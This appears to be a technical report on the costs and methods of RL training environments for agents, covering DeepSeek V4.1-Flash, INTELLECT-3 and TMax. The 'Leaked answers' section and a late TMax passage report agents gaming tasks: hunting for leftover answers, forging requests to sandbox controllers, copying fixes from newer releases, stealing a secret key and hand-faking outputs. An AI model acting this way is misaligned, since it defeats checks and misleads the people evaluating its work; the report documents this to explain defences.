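*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes a 552-billion-parameter open-weight model from September 2026. The model performs about as well as the best closed models on several standard agent tests, including Terminal-Bench 2.1 and AutomationBench, but trails them on command-line tasks that need expert scientific knowledge. DeepSeek used no new training algorithms and attributes essentially all the gains from post-training to more, better and more varied data and environments.

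DeepSeek also increased the compute, which makes this result less encouraging for developers who have little. Its charts show scores still rising as reinforcement learning continues, and it combined the results of several runs to go further. The report can't show how well a developer who had to stop early would have done with the same environments.

DeepSeek trains its own model to write tasks and rewards it for making them difficult and correct. For coding, several agents divide the work:

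1. One agent checks that a project runs in a container and that a program can verify the result. It then picks a starting point and plans the change and the tests.
2. Another sets up the container, writes the tests and the description, tries everything out and removes traces of the solution.
3. Several agents attempt the task.
4. An inspection agent reads the task and the attempts. It looks for errors, for tests that don't match the description and for ways to cheat.
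5. If it finds a problem, a repair agent fixes the task, which then goes through verification again.

The inspection is meant to catch faults that gold-patch validation misses, such as the contradictory tests in OpenSWE. The company also rechecks tasks whenever a new training run uses them, because the new attempts may expose faults that earlier ones did not. Any developer could copy this procedure, but it would require many more model calls per task.

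Small developers would find the raw material harder to copy, because they have few users to learn from. Some of the coding tasks start from public GitHub projects, but others come from the work sessions of DeepSeek's employees and partners. From these sessions, DeepSeek selects cases that were complex or that the model handled badly. For office work, the company studies how volunteers from the same groups use the model with their everyday software. It then builds imitations of the tools, including common business applications and specialized internal systems, and turns reported failures into new tasks.

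### 380,000 sandboxes at once

DeepSeek runs these tasks on a platform that Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*. One unit of the platform has about 160 machines, starts about 3 million sandboxes a day and has run about 380,000 at once. DeepSeek has several such units, and its total demand reached millions of simultaneous sandboxes while it was training V4.1. By comparison, Prime Intellect needed a little over 4,000 at once for INTELLECT-3's programming problems.

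The unit has 30,000 processor cores, about one for every 13 sandboxes. Sandboxes can share cores because they spend most of their time waiting for the model to write the next command, and about 90% of them use no more than 5% of the processor time they request. Orchard's cost estimates assumed two cores per sandbox, about 25 times as many. A developer who controls the machines could therefore save a lot of money by running more sandboxes on each core.

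Huang and colleagues also avoid copying whole containers. A sandbox typically reads only 4% to 13% of the files in its container image, so the platform fetches data when the sandbox reads it. In a test with 8,192 containers, this cut the total time from over an hour to about 35 minutes. The techniques for saving memory and processor time rely on existing Linux features, and DeepSeek has released some of its storage software, so anyone with the engineers to set it up can get much of this efficiency.

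Agents build environments on the same platform. An agent installs software and edits files in a sandbox, then takes a snapshot from which the platform can start any number of new sandboxes. An internal system checks the quality of each environment before researchers use it. Builders work under separate accounts, and the platform clears leftover files so that the reference answer doesn't end up in the snapshot.

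### Leaked answers and crashed machines

Even so, agents found answers or tried to. DeepSeek's agents searched system files and logs for leftover answers, and some tried to send forged requests to the software that controlled their sandboxes. Others downloaded a newer release of the program they were working on, looking for code that already did what the task asked for. A test suite that checks only the final code would pass a solution copied from that release.

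Smaller models do this as well. When Xiaomi trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in SWE-bench containers that still held later changes to the code, the model learned to look up the real fix. Scale-SWE's setup script prevents this by deleting the code's change history.

Agents also did damage accidentally. One searched every file on its system and crashed the operating system's core. Another ran a command that prints text forever and filled tens of gigabytes of storage. DeepSeek now restricts which files and websites each sandbox can reach, and counts an attempt that crashes its environment as a failure. Huang and colleagues warn that these controls solve only part of the problem. An environment that worked well for last year's models may need new defenses for stronger ones, which developers using free environments have to add themselves.

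### What labs pay for environments

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. To learn what such money buys, Barber and Denain gathered information for the research group Epoch AI from 18 people at environment sellers, frontier labs and newer AI companies. Their sample is small and includes sellers, but buyers and sellers gave similar prices.

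| What a lab buys | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive use | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

A blog post, *The data industry is still immature*, mentions reports of environments costing more than $1 million each. The two sets of figures may be compatible, because one copied application can support hundreds of tasks. For example, a $300,000 copy with 500 tasks at $1,500 each would cost $1.05 million in total.

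Labs pay a premium for exclusivity that is about what a seller would lose by not offering the same task to four or five labs. Since labs will pay this much to keep an environment from their rivals, these environments are unlikely to become public soon.

SemiAnalysis explains that labs outsource environment building partly because copying existing websites is slow, routine programming. But one lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many sellers use an AI model to make buggy website copies that are useless for training. The interviewees most wanted environments that resist reward hacking, and they struggled most with keeping quality high as the number of tasks grew. Labs have also begun to build more environments themselves, to avoid sellers' margins and keep their plans secret. Chinese labs reportedly prefer to build their own because they find the environments on sale poor.

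More recent figures show a growing industry, but most don't isolate environments. Mercor, which hires experts to write training data and assess models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from foundation model developers, according to 茄子 (2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*). Much of that money pays for human feedback. The company bought an environment builder, Deeptune, in July, and in November it raised money at a $20 billion valuation (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Investors have also backed specialists such as Bespoke Labs, which raised $40 million (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

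### Tasks cost less than training on them

These large budgets are still small compared with spending on compute. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026, and an estimate by Mechanize that labs spend about $2,400 in compute on each task during reinforcement learning. Mechanize builds environments, so it has an interest in making them look cheap by comparison, but its estimate gives a rough sense of scale.

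Buying the roughly 227,000 coding and terminal tasks in Prime Intellect's July release would cost between $45 million and $454 million, at $200 to $2,000 each. Training on all of them would cost another $545 million, at $2,400 each. A developer who uses free environments would still have to pay for the training.

A developer could instead run only eight rollouts per task, which would cost about $4 million for the whole collection at the $2.25 or less that the OpenSWE team paid for each of GLM-4.7's attempts. But the model would learn much less from the hard tasks. Several interviewees were willing to use tasks that a model solves only 2% or 3% of the time. At a 2% success rate, there is an 85% chance that all eight rollouts fail (0.98⁸), but only an 8% chance that all 128 do (0.98¹²⁸). A lab that can afford 128 rollouts per task can therefore use tasks that are nearly worthless to a developer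 who can afford eight.

### Public and private collections compared

Xiaomi's figures allow a direct comparison with the public tasks.

| Domain | Xiaomi, January 2026 | Prime Intellect's release, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and terminal | About 120,000 | About 227,000 |
| Search | About 150,000 | About 138,000 |
| General tool use | About 50,000 | No separate category |
| Total | About 320,000 | About 365,000 |

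With the cleaned versions of SWE-rebench V2 and Multi-SWE, the public total of coding and terminal tasks falls to about 199,000, still more than Xiaomi had. DeepSeek describes how it makes tasks but gives no total. In one week of early 2026, its sandboxes used about 156,000 different workspaces, each holding a task's code and the software it needs. Prime Intellect stores about 135,000 container images. Workspaces and images don't match exactly, and DeepSeek's figure includes tests as well as training, but the public collection is similar in size.

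The closed labs may have far more tasks. If Anthropic had spent $1 billion entirely on tasks at the prices above, it could have bought between 500,000 and 5 million. This range is a guess based on a budget under discussion, and Anthropic hasn't published what it bought.

The public collection is clearly thinner for office work. Barber and Denain's interviewees named office work as a major area of growth, with tasks such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, reports on a startup that builds simulated jobs for agents. Public counterparts include WorkArena, Calendar Gym and Prime Intellect's General Agent, but General Agent's 4,504 tasks are less than a tenth of Xiaomi's 50,000 general ones. A model also invented General Agent's tasks, whereas DeepSeek bases its office tasks on what people actually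 do. Xiaomi's general tasks are as artificial as the public ones, so private tasks aren't always more realistic.

Researchers are starting to publish methods for filling this gap, such as *WorkFactory* (2026), which turns professionals' requests into executable training tasks. A useful collection may not need to be large. The Nemotron model that gained almost 24 points on an office benchmark was trained on 2,500 purpose-built tasks. At the prices labs pay, a similar set would cost between $500,000 and $5 million, too much for most small developers but affordable for a group that shares the result.

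The evidence on task length is weaker. Sellers expect demand to move toward long jobs that involve several applications, and coding environments have begun to include project trackers and editors as well as a repository. Most public coding tasks still require only one change to one project. In early 2026, half of DeepSeek's container sandboxes lasted less than about 17 minutes, and only 1% lasted more than about three hours. These figures measure how long the sandbox stayed open, and a person might need much longer for the same work. Still, short attempts evidently made up most of the training and testing at DeepSeek, one of the largest open-weight developers. The closed labs have not published comparable data.

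A developer who can't get private environments can still start from a model that has trained in them. DeepSeek has released the parameters of V4.1-Flash, so others can train the model further, record its solutions to public tasks or use it as the specialist in on-policy distillation. Running this 552-billion-parameter model takes several large GPUs, but the developer doesn't have to repeat the reinforcement learning that produced it.

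## INTELLECT-3: a large model trained on public environments

Prime Intellect relied on other companies' open-weight models to train INTELLECT-3, which it released in November 2025. The base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, came from Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai). It has 106 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion for each token, so running it takes much less compute than its size suggests. Prime Intellect did the post-training itself, using two rounds of imitation and then reinforcement learning. Senghaas and colleagues published the finished model, the training software and every environment they used. The run therefore shows what a developer with 512 chips could achieve with public environments at the time.

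### Imitating DeepSeek-R1

In the first round, the model learned general reasoning and conversation from about 6 million examples, totaling 217 billion tokens. Mathematics and code account for almost four-fifths of those tokens. NVIDIA and a second group had already published the examples as open datasets. The reasoning in these examples comes from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers.

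The second round, on tool use and long tasks, added three smaller datasets with about 165,000 examples in total. Prime Intellect made one of them, with 38,400 examples, by recording DeepSeek-R1 as it worked in environments from the company's Hub. The recordings contain 1.9 billion tokens, so the Hub's environments supplied under 1% of all the imitation data.

### Six kinds of environment

For reinforcement learning, Senghaas and colleagues used six kinds of environment.

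| Environment | Tasks | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 21,200 | Solves a problem and gives a final answer |
| Code | 8,600 | Writes a Python program in one attempt, which has to pass up to 15 tests |
| Science | 29,300 | Answers a question in physics, chemistry, biology or another field |
| Logic | 11,600 | Solves one of 29 kinds of puzzle, such as Sudoku |
| Search | 2,200 | Searches the web and reads pages to answer a question |
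| Software | Not reported | Fixes an issue in a GitHub project |

The first five add up to 72,900 tasks. For software, the team reports only that it stored more than 20,000 container images. The number of software tasks could be higher than that, because collections such as SWE-smith use one image for many tasks, or lower, if some images went unused.

In most of the counted tasks, the model answers a question and receives a score. Search, where the model acts over many steps, makes up only 3% of them. Agent training therefore depended heavily on the software environments. Senghaas and colleagues adjusted the mix during the run to balance the domains, but don't report how many rollouts each received.

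The INTELLECT-3 report does include a separate test of the search environment, which gives the model four tools for searching, opening a result, opening any web address, and submitting the answer. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model first imitated 884 recordings and then practiced for 122 steps, with 32 tasks per step and 16 rollouts per task. Its average reward rose, and because it saw each of the 2,200 tasks less than twice on average, it probably learned something about searching rather than just memorizing answers. This small experiment may be more relevant than the main run to a developer with limited compute.

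The team also used a 4-billion-parameter model to help choose tasks for the large one. The small model attempted each mathematics, code, science and logic problem 8 or 16 times, and the team used its success rates to remove problems that were too easy. A small model's failures are a less reliable guide to difficulty than its successes, since the large model may easily solve problems that the small one cannot.

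Prime Intellect published all the environments under its own name. Most of the tasks came from other groups' collections, although the code environment relied heavily on the company's own dataset. The Hub had more than 500 environments by then, and the company says it used only a small fraction of them. INTELLECT-3 is therefore good evidence that public tasks are useful, but it provides little evidence about the quality of what other contributors upload to the Hub.

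### 200 GPU-hours per step

The company used 512 NVIDIA H200 chips, in 64 machines with eight chips each, for two months. That period included both rounds of imitation, the reinforcement learning and several trial runs.

During reinforcement learning, 44 machines generated rollouts and 16 updated the model's parameters. A step used 16 rollouts on each of 256 tasks, or 4,096 in total, and took about 1,500 seconds:

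60 machines × 8 chips × 1,500 seconds ÷ 3,600 ≈ 200 GPU-hours

This is just under three minutes of GPU time per rollout. At that rate, one pass through the 72,900 counted tasks would take 285 steps, or about five days and 57,000 GPU-hours.

Running 512 chips continuously for the project's full 60 days would total 737,280 GPU-hours. The true figure must be somewhat lower, because some chips are always idle or under repair.

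Rental prices for the H200 vary widely. The cloud provider HPC-AI lists it at $2.50 per hour. Until January 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, charged $34.61 per hour for a machine with eight H200s, or $4.33 per chip, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. By mid-2026, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed an hourly price of $5.97 per chip in most regions.

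| Price per chip-hour | One step | Whole project, at most |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 (HPC-AI) | $500 | $1.8 million |
| $4.33 (AWS, late 2025) | $865 | $3.2 million |
| $5.97 (AWS, mid-2026) | $1,194 | $4.4 million |

The first two rows give the best range for what the run would have cost an outside customer at the time. Prime Intellect rents out GPUs itself, so it may have paid less. The range leaves out wages, sandboxes, Zhipu AI's spending on pretraining, and the cost of producing the published imitation data.

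Repeating the run in 2026 would probably have cost more. The investor Tunguz reported market prices that imply that the H200 rose from about $2.03 per hour in early March to $3.15 six weeks later. After that rise, a fixed dollar budget would have bought a third less training, while a cap on FLOP would have allowed the same amount.

### Why most of the chips generate rollouts

During INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning, 73% of the chips generated rollouts. A model generates a rollout one token at a time and may also have to wait for a sandbox or a web page. The trainer can process all the tokens of a finished rollout together, so it needs fewer chips to keep up.

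Rollouts also take very different amounts of time. If the trainer waited for all 4,096 to finish, most of the chips would sit idle until the few slowest rollouts were done. Senghaas and colleagues start a new group of rollouts whenever one finishes, and they load new parameters into the model while it is still writing. Without these mid-rollout updates, a step took more than twice as long, and would have used over 400 GPU-hours.

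A drawback of the method is that several versions of the model may write parts of the same rollout. The team discards any rollout that exceeds a limit of eight versions. The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains the model can also assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical parameters. These differences can ruin a run after several days.

To prevent this, the trainer divides its own probability for each token by the one recorded during the rollout and ignores the token if the ratio is below 0.5 or above 5. Suppose a token's recorded probability is 0.10 and the trainer calculates 0.02. The ratio is 0.2, so the trainer ignores the token. In trial runs with a competing algorithm, GSPO, rewards collapsed. Later developers can use the published software and skip many of these experiments, which used part of the 737,280 GPU-hours.

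Outsiders have since measured how hard it is to keep both groups of chips busy. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) used Prime Intellect's software to train a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on coding tasks. They assigned 192 H200s to rollouts and 64 to training, close to INTELLECT-3's ratio. The training chips still spent 30% of their time waiting. The system also discarded 60% of the rollouts it started, because by design it launched more than it needed and dropped the slowest once it had enough.

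In a second run, Chen and colleagues trained Zhipu AI's much larger GLM-5 with 128 chips on each side, and the training chips waited 74% of the time. The choice of tasks caused most of the problem. GLM-5 solved 55% of them in all 16 rollouts, so more than half of the groups gave no training signal, and the average reward stayed flat. Several of their other runs failed because of problems with Prime Intellect's sandboxes, such as leftover ones that used up the quota. These errors often appeared late, after the developer had paid for most of the run.

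The software has also become more efficient. In June 2026, Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* reported training GLM-5 on coding tasks with 28 machines, taking under five minutes for each step of 256 rollouts. Each rollout therefore took at most 4.4 minutes of GPU time, about 50% more than the 2.9 minutes for INTELLECT-3, even though GLM-5 has more than seven times as many parameters and its rollouts could be twice as long.

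### Results on reasoning tests

Senghaas and colleagues ran INTELLECT-3 and its competitors on six tests, using the same public code for all of them. GLM-4.5-Air is Zhipu AI's finished version of the base model that INTELLECT-3 also uses. GLM-4.5 is more than three times as large as INTELLECT-3, and the two DeepSeek models are more than six times as large.

| Test | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | GLM-4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
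|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 90.8 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 83.2 | 88.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 88.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 73.4 | 84.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (short programs) | 69.3 | 61.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 | 71.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 74.4 | 73.3 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.6 | 13.3 | 14.8 | 15.9 | 17.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 81.9 | 73.9 | 83.5 | 75.3 | 84.6 |

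The comparison with GLM-4.5-Air is the most useful because both models have the same pretraining. INTELLECT-3 did better on every test, so by this measure a smaller company working with public data beat the base model's maker at post-training. Some of the margins are too small to mean much. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so six points is fewer than two problems, and the difference on GPQA is about two questions out of 198. The 7.8-point lead on LiveCodeBench is firmer evidence because it amounts to about 35 of 454 problems.

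INTELLECT-3 also beat DeepSeek-R1, the model it had learned to imitate, on four of the six tests, including AIME 2025, where it led by 14.6 points. Imitation alone rarely takes a model that far past its teacher, so the base model or the reinforcement learning must have contributed substantially. Scores generally rose during reinforcement learning on the five tests that the team tracked, which suggests that the environments helped. But Zhipu AI trained GLM-4.5-Air with different imitation data as well as different environments, so INTELLECT-3's lead over that model can't be attributed to the environments alone.

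However, some larger models did better. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher than INTELLECT-3 on every benchmark except AIME, and GLM-4.6, Zhipu AI's newer model, scored higher on every benchmark except Humanity's Last Exam.

### Results on agent tests

Senghaas and colleagues describe INTELLECT-3 as strong on agent benchmarks, but none of the six tests in their comparison involves acting over many steps. Even on LiveCodeBench, the model writes a complete program in one response. The tests closely match the mathematics, code and science environments, and they provide almost no evidence about whether the search and software environments worked.

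Independent tests show much weaker agent skills. One catalogue lists INTELLECT-3 at 9.1% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult command-line tasks, and 26.6% on τ²-Bench, where an agent helps a simulated customer, but at 88% on the AIME 2025 math competition. MEO Advisors ranked it 61st on Terminal-Bench Hard, just behind gpt-oss-20b, a far smaller open-weight OpenAI model that scored 10.6%.

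These scores don't show how much the training helped, because the base model might have scored even lower. They also depend on the harness, and INTELLECT-3 was trained with different ones. Artificial Analysis (2026), which ran the tests, has since replaced both tests with harder versions, so newer models' scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a model that fails nine out of ten command-line tasks is a poor agent. INTELLECT-3 is evidence that public environments can support first-rate training in reasoning, but whether they can do the same for agents remains an open question.

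The choice of tasks is a likely reason for the gap. The four question-and-answer environments supplied nearly all of the counted tasks, and most of the imitation data was also reasoning. Prime Intellect seems to have concluded something similar, since it planned to continue with more agent tasks.

### After INTELLECT-3

Rewards and test scores were still rising when the team stopped training INTELLECT-3, so more compute would probably have let the model learn more from the public tasks. A developer whose budget or compute cap forces them to stop much earlier would miss even more of the improvement these tasks can provide.

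Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3.1* (2025) describes INTELLECT-3 after additional reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding, software engineering and agent tasks. All of the training environments are public too. The description includes no test scores, so it doesn't show whether the extra training made INTELLECT-3 a better agent. INTELLECT-3.1 appears to be the latest model in the series.

Developers can copy the method on a much smaller scale. The training software is free for commercial use and runs on anything from one GPU to more than a thousand. The worked examples in Prime Intellect's *PRIME-RL* include training a 0.6-billion-parameter model to reverse text, which takes a few minutes on one consumer graphics card, and training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to play Wordle, which takes a few hours on two to four data-center GPUs. These examples help developers learn the software, but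 they don't produce useful agents.

A later experiment is closer to what a small company might want. In July 2026, Prime Intellect reported training GLM-4.5-Air as a coding agent on Scale-SWE's public tasks, using six H200 machines for two days. That is 2,304 GPU-hours, about 0.3% of the maximum for INTELLECT-3, and would cost between $5,800 and $13,800 at the rental prices above. The company says the model became a stronger and more efficient coding agent. The run was much cheaper partly because it covered only one skill and apparently started from Zhipu AI's post-trained model.

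## TMax and SERA: training agents on small budgets

The INTELLECT-3 project used 512 chips for two months, and the resulting model was strong at reasoning but failed nine out of ten hard command-line tasks. TMax trains much smaller models only for command-line work, in one to two days on eight machines. Ivison, Yin and colleagues published the tasks, training code and models in *TMAX* (2026). Most of the team works at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, or the University of Washington.

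They measure progress mainly on Terminal-Bench, which gives an agent a command line in a sandbox and runs tests on the result. Version 2.1 has 89 tasks. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) describes one that requires the agent to train a program to classify Yelp reviews. The finished program must be smaller than 150 MB and correctly classify at least 62% of a private set of reviews. An agent gets credit for a task only if it passes all of the task's tests.

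### Nine draws for every task

Tasks built from repositories are mostly about fixing bugs, so Ivison and colleagues generated theirs from scratch. For each task, a program draws a value for nine properties:

- the subject area, the type of skill and three to five specific skills
- the kind of user who is asking, and the programming language
- the length of the solution, and how complex its commands are
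- the kind of file that comes with the task, and the kind of verifier

Google's Gemini 3 Pro then writes matching instructions, files, a container recipe and tests. For example, one draw might specify a security task in Python that takes 30 to 60 commands. Gemini could write instructions for building a filter that cleans web form input, and a verifier that tests the filter on attacks and harmless inputs. The filter has to block every attack and leave every harmless input unchanged.

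Other verifiers accept any result above a threshold, such as a program that runs at least 1.3 times as fast as before. Still others compare the agent's program with a reference program on random inputs. Designers can make a task harder by raising the threshold or adding inputs. Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash succeeds in 49% of its attempts at TMax tasks, compared with 92% for Endless Terminals, an earlier collection of generated tasks.

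Ivison and colleagues also measure how evenly a collection covers nine subject areas:

balance = e^H ÷ 9, where H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of tasks in each area, and e^H is the number of equally common areas that would give the same variety. TMax scores 0.997, equivalent to 9.0 areas. SWE-smith scores 0.146, equivalent to 1.3 areas, because 95% of its tasks are software engineering.

### Three weak verifiers out of four

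The first version had 14,601 tasks, and most of them were faulty. Ivison and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol check every task for problems and then fix the three most common kinds.

| Judge's finding | Tasks | Share | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier too weak | 11,160 | 76.4% | 10,990 |
| Answer or tests visible from the start | 1,592 | 10.9% | 1,018 |
| No problem | 1,125 | 7.7% | – |
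| Instructions contradict the verifier | 441 | 3.0% | 432 |
| Other problems | 283 | 1.9% | 0 |

The final set has 13,565 tasks, of which 12,440 were repaired and 1,125 were already sound. Gold-patch validation would have missed most of the faults in the repaired tasks, because a verifier that checks only half of the work still passes a correct solution and fails an untouched sandbox. Other public collections validated only this way may therefore have many weak verifiers too.

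The 76.4% figure comes from one model's grading, and the same model repaired the tasks without grading them again. Training results are better evidence. Ivison and colleagues trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter model on the original tasks and another on the repaired ones. They tested both on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on Terminal-Bench Lite, a separate set of 100 tasks on which small models score higher. Repair raised the Lite score from 59.8% to 65.6%. The score on version 2.1 rose from 27.3% to 29.6%, a difference of two tasks, which is within the margin of error.

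A developer who gets TMax through Prime Intellect's July release should check whether it is the repaired version, because it has 14,600 tasks, almost exactly the number before repair. Prime Intellect confirmed that all 14,600 sandboxes start correctly, but that test doesn't detect weak verifiers.

Ivison and colleagues skipped the usual step of having a strong model attempt each task to find the impossible ones. Their trainer instead discards any group of rollouts with identical rewards and runs more tasks until it has enough useful groups. On about 40% of the tasks it runs, every rollout fails. Skipping the check saves money for whoever builds the collection, but everyone who trains on it spends compute on the wasted rollouts.

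### The price of one run

The main run started from Qwen3.5 9B. Each training step used eight tasks with 32 rollouts each, and a rollout could contain up to 64 commands. The run lasted 500 steps. Two machines with H100 chips updated the model while six generated rollouts. If each machine had eight chips, as is usual, one to two days comes to:

8 machines × 8 chips × 24 to 48 hours = 1,536 to 3,072 GPU-hours

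At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost between $3,100 and $6,100. Ivison and colleagues estimate that the sandboxes would have cost another $3,150 at Daytona, a commercial service. That would be a third to a half of the total, even though the containers mostly sit idle between commands. The team avoided this charge by running the sandboxes on its own cluster. If Orchard's savings carry over, a developer might pay about $1,500 to run them on plain rented cloud machines, or $300 on spare capacity.

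A run of this size goes through roughly 7,000 tasks in 500 steps, plus some that the model always solves, because each step needs eight useful groups and discards about six in which every rollout fails. That is about half of the tasks in TMax and 3% of the 227,000 coding and terminal tasks in Prime Intellect's release. A developer with this budget will never use most of the public tasks, so choosing the right few thousand matters much more than having access to all of them.

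The estimate covers one successful run, and many of the team's runs failed. Training often collapsed after about 300 steps. Larger groups helped, as did calculating the model's last layer at higher precision, which brought the probabilities from the training software and the rollout software closer together. The team was surprised to find that more reliable sandboxes could also let training run smoothly to 1,000 steps instead of collapsing at 300. Later developers can apply these lessons from the start, but they still need someone who can keep hundreds of containers running.

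### Thirteen tasksets under one recipe

Public tasksets usually come with results from different base models trained in different ways. Ivison and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 9B on 13 of these tasksets, using the same settings each time.

| Taskset | Tasks | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 49.4% | 20.5% |
| TerminalTraj | 5,138 | 52.5% | 15.9% |
| TermiGen | 3,556 | 54.7% | 21.2% |
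| LiteCoder | 602 | 56.5% | 22.0% |
| OpenThoughts-Agent | 5,000 | 59.4% | 22.7% |
| CLI-Gym | 1,524 | 61.6% | 24.6% |
| SETA | 4,567 | 59.2% | 26.5% |
| CalibForge | 5,431 | 59.9% | 26.5% |
| Terminal-Lego | 15,048 | 63.2% | 26.5% |
| RST | 37,484 | 63.4% | 27.3% |
| SWE-smith | 59,136 | 60.2% | 27.3% |
| Endless Terminals | 2,492 | 62.0% | 28.4% |
| Facet | 6,020 | 61.3% | 28.8% |
| TMax | 13,565 | 65.6% | 29.6% |

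TMax comes first on both tests, but its lead is small. The top eight scores on version 2.1 are within about three points of each other, and each has a standard error of nearly two. The team that built TMax also ran the comparison and developed the recipe on TMax. The table still shows that a developer can choose among at least half a dozen free collections and expect a similar gain.

The number of tasks in a library made little difference here. Endless Terminals, with 2,492 tasks, did as well as SWE-smith, with 59,136. This makes sense if a training run uses only a few thousand tasks. SWE-smith's result is also encouraging because its cheap artificial bugs were not designed to teach general terminal work.

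The runs had the same number of steps but used different amounts of compute. By the end of training on Endless Terminals, the model solved so many tasks on every attempt that each step needed seven times the minimum number of rollouts. Endless Terminals is therefore a much worse choice than TMax for developers with limited GPU-hours, despite the similar score.

OpenThoughts-Agent, another open project, had already compared several tasksets and found that which one is used can change results considerably. Its first version, from December 2025, converted an old collection of short instructions and matching shell commands into reinforcement learning tasks. Ivison and colleagues report that these tasks added little to a model that had already learned from recordings, which they take as a sign that such tasks are too simple.

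### Bigger models gained less

| Model | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 7.1% → 18.2% | 1.9% → 5.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 33.6% → 54.3% | 15.5% → 24.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 49.4% → 65.6% | 20.5% → 29.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 74.2% → 77.4% | 43.6% → 43.9% |

After training, the 4-billion-parameter model beat the untrained 9-billion-parameter one. But the trained 9B model remained 14 points behind the untrained 27B model on version 2.1, and the same training barely changed the 27B model's score. Ivison and colleagues point out that the 27B model comes from a newer and much better family, which leaves less to improve. Its maker has probably already trained it on similar work. The team used the same settings for every size, so harder tasks or a longer run might have helped.

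Switching to a newer base model can easily raise scores more than such a run. Qwen3.8 27B scored 58.4% on version 2.1 when Vals AI tested it, almost 15 points above the trained 27B model. The scores come from different harnesses, but Vals AI used Terminus 2, which Ivison and colleagues found harder for small models. A developer with a few thousand dollars should probably look for a better open-weight model before training an old one.

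### Other harnesses and other work

The 9B model trained only in the team's own harness, a variant of mini-SWE-agent, but the training carried over well to other harnesses. Its score on Terminal-Bench Lite rose by 13.7 points in OpenHands, 12.9 in mini-SWE-agent and 8.2 in Terminus 2. Le and colleagues found no such transfer to an unfamiliar harness, but they trained a weaker model on a fixed set of recordings instead of fresh attempts.

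On SWE-bench Verified, the model's score rose from 46.2% to 55.3% without any training on GitHub issues. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions, its score rose from 72.2% to 93.3%. The model had a terminal for these problems and had learned to use it for geometry, so its AIME score isn't comparable with INTELLECT-3's, which was achieved without tools.

Ivison and colleagues also tested whether a developer needs a stronger model to write the tasks. They had Qwen3.5 9B do every step itself, including judging and repairing the tasks, and got 3,100 tasks. Training on these raised its own score on version 2.1 from 20.5% to 27.3%, the same as RST and SWE-smith. A model can apparently write useful tasks that it can't yet solve reliably. This could help developers who have no access to the leading models, though the team tried it with only one model.

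The trained model also tried to cheat. In one test task, it was supposed to break a cipher but instead imported the secret key from the program's internals. In another, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, then made placeholder files with the same names and wrote the expected table by hand. It noted the problem in its written reasoning both times. Both attempts scored zero, but a weaker verifier might have rewarded them.

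### The distance to the frontier

As of 1 October 2026, Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 87.3%, about 58 points above TMax's 9B model. Both models ran in Terminus 2, which requires agents to send raw keystrokes. The 9B model scored almost 20 points lower on the Lite set in Terminus 2 than in its own harness, so the gap would probably be wider if all three models ran in Terminus 2. Ivison and colleagues also left out one of the 89 tasks because their sandboxes couldn't run it.

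Scores from different testers are hard to compare, even for the same model. The table shows six results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on version 2.1. The first and third come from R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), and the second and fourth come from Terminal-Bench's official leaderboard.

| Tester | Harness | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not given | 88.0% |
| Terminal-Bench | Codex CLI | 83.4% |
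| Anthropic | mini-SWE-agent | About 81% |
| Terminal-Bench | Terminus 2 | 78.2% |
| Vals AI | Terminus 2 | 76.4% |
| Vals AI | Codex | 57.3% |

The 31-point spread is more than three times the gain from TMax. Faster sandboxes alone can raise a score, because an agent that installs software quickly is less likely to run out of time. TMax's before-and-after comparisons are much more trustworthy because the team ran both tests in the same harness and sandboxes.

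*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 of the benchmark. The repairs in version 2.1 raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but barely changed their ranking. On version 2.0, TMax's 9B model scored 33.0%, against 26.2% for OpenThoughts-Agent's 32B model, which used an older base model.

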